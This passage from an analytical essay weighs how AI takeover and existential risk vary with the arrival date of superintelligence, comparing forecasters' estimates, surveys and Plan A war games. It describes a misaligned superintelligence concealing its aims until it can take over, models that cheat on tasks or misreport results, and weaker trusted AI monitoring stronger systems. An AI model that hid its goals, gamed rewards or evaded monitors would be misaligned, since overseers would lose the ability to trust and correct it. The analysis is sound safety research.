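If superintelligence arrives late, China may by then be able to make advanced chips at home. It may be better at building factories quickly, which would matter more if chip production drives a late intelligence explosion. The other forecaster also expects the American lead to shrink, and gives the United States a 95% chance of winning the race to AGI in the 2027 case and 50% in the 2045 case.

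These figures are about who gains power, and a Chinese superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be harder to align than an American one. Who develops superintelligence affects the risk of misalignment mainly through how much they hurry and whether they use what safety researchers have learned. Both give some reason to prefer an early arrival. A few companies in one country can agree not to rush more easily than many companies in several countries. Most of today's leading companies also say they take the danger seriously, and their successors may not. Forethought adds that safety researchers now work at or with these companies, so their methods are more likely to be adopted. The researchers would have less access to a government project, and less still to one in China.

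This advantage may be smaller than it looks. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so they already put more pressure on each other to hurry than a rival seven months behind does. By December 2026 they had reached a voluntary accord but no binding agreement to slow down. A single government project could even face less pressure to hurry than several private ones, as long as no other country was close behind.

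Having more developers can also make it more likely that at least one system is misaligned, but less likely that a misaligned system takes over. Suppose three companies build superintelligence at about the same time, and each system has an independent 20% chance of being misaligned. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 49%, but the chance that all three are is less than 1%. Aligned systems might then be able to expose or restrain a misaligned one. If all three companies make the same mistakes, the chance that all the systems are misaligned could be as high as 20%, so having more developers would offer little protection.

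On AXRP, Lifland was unsure how correlated the alignment of different companies' AIs would be. He thought rival AIs could help monitor for one that had escaped, and that having three companies would make it much harder for one group to seize power. But he expected small leads to matter more near superintelligence. The company with the best AI would gain more from each chip than its rivals would, so it might buy theirs. During a fast takeoff, even a two-month lead could mean a very large difference in ability.

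The mix of developers is one of the few differences that a delay can cause directly. If only the current leaders slow down, others catch up, and more developers, or different ones, are competing when superintelligence arrives. An agreement that also binds the countries and companies trailing them would prevent much of this. A two-year delay would probably leave the same few companies in front, but a 15-year delay might not.

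If superintelligence arrives late, AI will also be more deeply built into the economy. Forethought weakly expects this to help, since governments and businesses would have learned to use AI well, although propaganda and biological weapons made with AI could spread too. Deeper integration could also make a takeover easier. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned superintelligence exists by December 2027 but waits until 2030 to take over openly, because it first needs robots and factories that can run without people. Many of those robots and factories might already exist by 2045. However, Lifland thinks the two-year wait would offer little protection, because in the scenario humans have already lost any real chance of regaining control by the end of 2027.

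### What the date reveals about the world

A common cause, such as caution, can also link the arrival date to the risk. A society that takes the danger seriously may regulate AI, test it for longer and spend more on alignment. Superintelligence then arrives later and is safer, but the delay itself doesn't make it safer. A company delayed two years by a lawsuit gains none of this safety unless it uses the time well.

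An early superintelligence could instead be less likely to be misaligned than a late one, if misalignment makes AI less useful. A company can't leave AI to run its research if the AI cheats on tasks or misreports its results. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project thinks it plausible that problems with alignment and sound reasoning, more than a lack of technical skill, will delay the full automation of coding. In that case, an earlier arrival would be a sign that these problems were easier to solve.

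In an invented example, superintelligence arrives in either 2028 or 2040, and the date itself doesn't affect the risk of misalignment. In the first version, half of all possible worlds are cautious and half are careless. The risk is 20% in a cautious world and 60% in a careless one, and superintelligence arrives in 2028 in 10% of cautious worlds and 80% of careless ones. In the second version, worlds differ instead in how easy alignment is. The risk is 10% in the easy half and 60% in the hard half, and superintelligence arrives in 2028 in 70% of easy worlds and 30% of hard ones.

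| What differs between worlds | Risk given arrival in 2028 | Risk given arrival in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 56% | 27% |
| Ease of alignment | 25% | 45% |

A later arrival looks about half as risky in the top row and almost twice as risky in the bottom row, but moving the date would not change anyone's safety in either case. Selection effects like these apply only to the evidential reading.

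It is hard to tell which of them is stronger. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out most of the effect of caution, because they assume the fastest feasible development. A late date can also have causes that aren't reassuring, such as a war or a collapse in investment. An early date is only limited reassurance too. To be useful, an AI has to be reliable at the work people give it and can check, but it could still have goals that become dangerous only once it is able to take control. Models that cheat have already become useful enough to speed up AI research.

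### Forethought's verdict

Forethought thinks the risk of AI takeover is quite likely lower on longer timelines, though it considers the safety of current methods the best argument against this view. One reason is that more people and money will have gone into preventing takeover. Another is that arrival in 2035 or 2045 rather than 2027 would allow 8 to 18 more years of progress in mathematics, philosophy, cybersecurity and other fields that alignment and governance can draw on. AI of roughly the current level might speed up that progress.

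The remaining reason is takeoff speed. Forethought thinks the most promising defences use weaker, trusted AI systems to restrain stronger ones. The weaker systems can monitor the stronger ones, help train them, protect important computers from attack and contribute to alignment research. If capabilities rise too quickly, the trusted systems fall too far behind to do any of this well. Forethought expects that in the 2027 case people would have little time to use human-level AI under their control before superintelligence arrived, but in the 2045 case they might be able to use a great deal of it.

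Forethought gives no figures for takeover risk at each date, and its reasons don't all support a delay equally. Resources and knowledge would build up during almost any delay in which people kept working. But Forethought expects the slower takeoff in worlds where AI is hard to improve, so a treaty that postponed superintelligence to 2045 might bring the extra knowledge without the slower takeoff.

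## Risk estimates by arrival date

Many people who work on AI safety have a p(doom), a single estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These estimates are best guesses, because nobody has a scientific way to determine the odds (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Far fewer have said how their estimate depends on when AI arrives. Among those who have, most expect a later arrival to be safer, but they disagree about how much safer.

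### Forecasts for five periods

In September 2022, Eli Lifland asked readers of two online forums to estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, given AGI's arrival in each of five different periods (*Forecasting thread*, elifland 2022). He wrote that he knew of no survey on how this risk varies with AGI's arrival date. His own estimates fell from 65% for AGI before 2025 to 45% for AGI after 2060.

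Lifland called these numbers exploratory. He started from an overall risk of about 50% and divided the other 50% into three ways of avoiding catastrophe:

- 10% for worlds where alignment isn't very hard and common-sense precautions are enough. He thought the date would make little difference here.
- 20% for worlds where researchers solve it mostly through hard technical work, probably with weaker AI systems helping to align stronger ones. More time would probably help, because the field could grow, but it might also mean less time with strong systems.
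- 20% for worlds where a coordinated slowdown gives researchers plenty of time with systems that are useful to study but not yet too dangerous. He wasn't sure a later date would help, because the leading developers might by then be less concerned about alignment. He guessed that it would help slightly, since there would probably be more warning shots.

His curve is shallow because he expected the date to matter much in only one of these three cases.

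About 40 people answered each question. The thread also led to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). Its figures appear under the heading "My Prediction", so they may come from one forecaster instead of the whole crowd. The table compares them with the thread's median answers and with the answers of three individuals, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

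| Risk if AGI arrives | Before 2025 | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Greenblatt | 73% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Median in the thread | 87% | 74% | 65% | 46% | 34% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 50% | 28% | 16% | 15% |

Nearly 40 people answered for both 2025–2030 and the period after 2060, and all but two gave the later period a lower risk. One of the two thought the risk would fall until the 2030s and then rise. Some of those who gave the later period a lower risk thought the risk was small at every date. Quintin Pope's estimate, for example, fell from 6% to 4%, a larger proportional fall than Lifland's.

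This agreement is weak evidence that r(t) falls. The forecasters read two forums where the arguments for "later is safer" are familiar, so they probably weren't reasoning independently. The thread also didn't define AGI, as one reader noticed. And the forecasts are nearly impossible to check, because at most one of the five can be compared with a real outcome. AGI didn't arrive before 2025, for example, so nobody will ever know whether 65% or 95% was the better answer for that period.

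The forecasts also give the chance of catastrophe rather than of misalignment. Lifland told a reader that he wasn't assuming a misaligned AGI must cause an existential catastrophe, so his chance of misalignment at each date could be higher than the figures in the table.

Kokotajlo was surprised by how high his risk estimates for late arrivals were. He had previously said people would probably be fine if Paul Christiano and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who both expected AGI later than he did, were right about timelines. But he realised AGI could arrive in 2042 even if they were wrong. For example, a frightening accident in 2025 might be followed by a ban that lasts 15 years, until North Korea builds AGI. By then AI would be cheaper to make, the hardware overhang would be larger and takeoff would be faster. He thought the risk was higher in such worlds, which raised his average for late arrivals.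 He was fairly confident that an early AGI would be very dangerous, but very unsure about a late one.

### How much new dates change the total

In 2022 Lifland thought AGI would probably arrive after 2040. He gave a 1% chance to arrival before 2025, 8% to 2025–2030, 28% to 2030–2040, 25% to 2040–2060 and 38% to later dates. Weighting his risk for each period by these probabilities gives his total:

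0.01 × 65% + 0.08 × 60% + 0.28 × 55% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.38 × 45% = 50.45%

If someone kept his risk estimate for each period but expected AGI much sooner, with illustrative weights of 0, 60, 30, 7 and 3% on the five periods, the total risk would be about 57.4%. The chance of AGI before 2030 would rise from 9% to 60%, but the total risk would rise by only seven percentage points.

The same change in dates matters more on the steeper curves.

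| Curve | Total with Lifland's 2022 dates | Total with the earlier dates | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 50% | 57% | 7 |
| Greenblatt | 35% | 47% | 12 |
| Metaculus | 22% | 40% | 18 |
| Median in the thread | 49% | 68% | 19 |
| Kokotajlo | 61% | 82% | 21 |

With the 2022 dates, Lifland's curve and the thread's median curve give almost the same total p(doom), so comparing only the totals would have hidden the disagreement between them. With the earlier dates, the totals are 11 points apart.

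Between the middle of 2025–2030 and the middle of 2040–2060, Lifland's curve falls by about 0.4 percentage points a year, the thread's median by 1.2 and Kokotajlo's by 1.8. McAleese's guess of one point a year is within this range. If these rates applied to a deliberate delay, a two-year delay would lower the risk by roughly one to three and a half points. But they may not apply, because the forecasters were estimating the evidential r(t), not the effect of moving the date.

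*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates for several stages of AI but doesn't attach a risk to any of them. Lifland thinks that only many years of slowdown would make the risk very small. His 2022 curve was still at 45% for arrival after 2060, so he seems to expect a long, deliberate slowdown to reduce the risk much more than the curve would imply. The two views are compatible, because people who slow AI down to solve alignment would probably use the time better than people who happen to get AGI late.

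### A delay that comes with a plan

In his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the current race continues. According to the podcast's summary, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if governments adopt Plan A, his team's proposal for a slowdown. In the team's scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. If the later date explained the whole difference between the two estimates, the risk would fall by at least 3.5 percentage points for each year of delay, about twice as fast as on Kokotajlo's 2022 curve.

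However, the two figures describe different outcomes. Losing control might not lead to a total catastrophe, which could also come from a third world war, another of Kokotajlo's worries. Such estimates can vary greatly with how the outcome is defined. A Metaculus question from will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, had a forecast of 2%, while the Metaculus figure for existential catastrophe if AGI arrives in 2025–2029 is 50%.

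The plan also changes much more than the date. Companies would have to publish what happens in the data centres where they train their most powerful models, including their training and alignment methods. Scientists everywhere and rival companies could then look for mistakes, and the rivals would have a reason to persuade regulators that a competitor's system was dangerous. The plan would also let companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so no single project gains an overwhelming lead. If the agreement collapses, governments are supposed to destroy the computing power built since it began, to limit the hardware overhang.

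Some parts of the plan reduce the risk by using the extra time well. Kokotajlo says that companies now train models partly on programming tasks where a model can earn a reward only by cheating, because the tasks can't be solved as intended. The companies try to find and remove these tasks, but in a race this isn't their highest priority. With more time they could clean the data properly. They could also keep models that reason in ordinary language, even if a race would have pushed them towards a design that turned out to be five times as efficient but whose reasoning people can't read.

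Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts give a rough idea of how much the arrival date affects the risk. In 2022 he put the risk at 90% for AGI in 2025–2030 and 75% for AGI in the 2030s. Under Plan A, AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, but he puts the risk at 15%. Taken at face value, the later date accounts for 15 points of the fall from 90% to 15%, and the rest of the plan accounts for 60. However, his views may have changed in the four years between the estimates. The 15% also assumes that the United States and China have already agreed to a demanding treaty, which would itself be a good sign about the world.

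War games run by Kokotajlo's team are another way to separate the effect of extra time from the effects of the rest of Plan A. The team has run about 100 games, with players representing governments, companies and the AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China having agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In one of them, though, the players limited computing power without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AI systems, and the systems couldn't do alignment research. Several years later, the players had learned little. A new administration then removed the limits, AI quickly advanced to superintelligence, and misaligned systems took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice.

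These games can't measure the risk, because the person playing the AI systems decides whether they are aligned. But they suggest why a delay alone might achieve little. If the agreement broke down and governments destroyed the new computing power, Kokotajlo thinks the world would be no worse off than without a deal, and maybe somewhat better off, because alignment science would have advanced and more people would understand the danger. This is close to a judgement about delay alone, and the benefit it describes is far smaller than a fall in risk from over 50% to 15%.

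Greenblatt's more recent estimates, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), raise the same difficulty. Greenblatt describes five situations, in decreasing order of political will to prevent misalignment. In the first, strong international cooperation gives people about ten years for safety work. In the second, the US government secures one to three years, and in the third, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. In the fourth, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power, and in the fifth, almost nobody tries to prevent misalignment.

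Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% in the first situation to 75% in the last. In the 2022 thread, his estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe fell only from 53% for arrival in 2025–2030 to 28% for arrival after 2060. The estimates don't cover identical outcomes and were made more than three years apart, but he seems to think that what people do before superintelligence arrives matters much more than the year it arrives. More time is part of what makes his best case good, but ten extra years shouldn't be expected to reduce the risk to 7% if people act as they do in his last situation.

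### One estimate for many decades

Many well-known estimates cover several decades at once, so they don't show how the risk varies with the arrival date. In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results. Lifland later did the same with his own probabilities.

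| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI capable enough to plan and gain power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 75% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great harm, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
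| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **30%** |

The date appears only in the first premise, but shorter timelines can affect the other probabilities too. Those are averages over all the dates at which such AI might arrive before 2070, so an earlier arrival changes them if the risk depends on the date. Raising only the first probability, from Carlsmith's 65% to 95%, would increase his total from about 5.1% to 7.5%, but that calculation leaves out any change in the others.

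Suppose Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise was an average over two periods. He might have thought it 60% likely that alignment would be this hard if the AI arrived before 2035, because researchers would know less, and 35% likely if it arrived later. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the average is 40%. If early arrival is now 80% likely, the average rises to 55%. Together with the higher first premise, this raises the total to about 10.3%. The fourth and fifth premises might also need to change, since people would have had less time to respond to warning shots or improve their defences.

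In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had gone up to more than 10%. The note gives no new numbers for the six premises. He may have come to expect AI sooner, become more pessimistic about alignment at every date, or both, so the increase doesn't show how his r(t) changes with arrival date.

Lifland's estimates are also more consistent than they look, because most of the apparent disagreement comes from whether they assume that AI arrives. In his review of Carlsmith's report he put the risk at 30%, or about 35–40% counting other catastrophes involving AI, and in the 2022 thread he put it at about 50%. But the figures in the review include a 35% chance that sufficiently powerful AI doesn't arrive by 2070. Dividing 35–40% by the 65% chance that it does arrive gives 54–62%. In the thread, his average risk for AGI before 2060 was 54%.

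Even experienced forecasters can confuse risk estimates that assume AGI arrives with estimates that don't. One forecasting group gave a 38% risk of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070, and a 25% risk of catastrophe through misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The group concluded that takeover made up about two-thirds of the risk. But the 25% allowed for the possibility that powerful AI wouldn't arrive. Dividing it by the group's 81% chance of arrival gives about 31%, which is more than four-fifths of 38%.

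In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland also argues that Carlsmith's method of splitting the path to catastrophe into steps tends to make estimates too low, partly because people find it hard to account for the number of developers and other actors. One careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster, and the number of developers also depends on the arrival date.

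### Surveys

Most surveys ask about dates and risks separately. *AGI x-risk timelines*, a 2022 forum post, illustrated why this matters with a survey in which people working on AI risk gave a median of 30% for existential risk from AI systems that don't do what their makers intended. Most of them presumably expected AGI more than ten years later, so their estimate of the risk if AGI arrived within ten years would probably have been higher. The post proposed asking people for the year by which they see a 10% chance of AGI, and then for the risk if it arrives in that year.

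Without such answers, one rough test is whether average risk estimates rise when average timelines shorten. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2022 and again, on a larger scale, in 2023. The date by which respondents saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5% in both years.

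This may be only weak evidence against the claim, because even people who accept it might not have raised their answers noticeably. On Lifland's curve, moving AGI from after 2060 to the 2040–2060 period raises the risk from 45% to 50%, an increase of one-ninth. The same proportional increase would raise a 5% estimate to about 5.6%, and the increase on the thread's median curve would raise it to about 6.8%. Many people answer such questions in round numbers like 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median could easily stay at 5% in either case.

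The wording of the question also made more difference than the 13-year change in dates. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10% in both years. The median for AI in general was 5%, even though that question also covered other ways AI could cause such an outcome. Estimates that can double when the question gets narrower are too rough to show an increase of half a point or even two points.

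Other news could also have cancelled out the effect of shorter timelines. ChatGPT, released between the two surveys, may have made AGI seem closer while making some researchers more hopeful that AI could learn to follow instructions. If shorter timelines raised someone's risk estimate by two points and this hope lowered it by two, the estimate would stay the same even though the person believed that r(t) falls. The two surveys also included different people, so their medians don't show how individuals changed their minds. A rise in the median would have been just as hard to interpret, since bad news about alignment could also have caused it.

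Surveys from 2026 have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel when an AI system would outperform all but the best professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the expert expected it by 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events, expected it by 2047.

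The panel was also more likely to think that AI would transform society by 2040 than it had been nine months earlier, and 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. But the published results don't include a probability of catastrophe. Someone who expects AI in 2035 to be hugely important and good for the country could still think it would be safer in 2045.

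Many national security professionals also worry about both the timing and the risk. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and more than half thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was at or above the level they considered acceptable. These answers don't show that they would worry less if AI came later.

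A survey of AI safety leaders compared each person's timeline with their estimate of the risk. The organisers of a summit on existential risk questioned attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People with shorter timelines tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25, so differences in timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

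We would expect a weak correlation even if nearly everyone there thought that r(t) falls. The middle half of the respondents expected AGI between 2031 and 2036, while their estimates of the risk ranged from 5% to 95%. On Lifland's curve, the risk changes by only about two percentage points in five years, which would be hard to see among differences that large. The question also covered causes other than AI, and some respondents disagreed about what counts as disempowerment.

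The correlation could also appear if everyone thought the date had no effect on the risk. For example, people who think AI is easy to improve might expect it both to come soon and to be hard to control. A commenter on the results said the organisers had invited people partly because of their views, so the group may not represent the field.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* examined why people who are worried about AI and people who are sceptical disagree about the risk. The median pair's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by 22.7 percentage points. The researchers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030, including some about AI capabilities, and that might narrow this gap. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow it by only about 1.2 points.

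If the two sides had agreed on r(t) and disagreed only about when AI would arrive, clear evidence about its progress by 2030 should have brought them much closer. Their small expected change suggests that they disagree more about how dangerous advanced AI would be at any given date, or about what will happen long after 2030. But 1.2 points is an average over possible answers, so an unlikely event, such as a large jump in AI's abilities, could change people's minds a great deal if it happened and still add little to the average.
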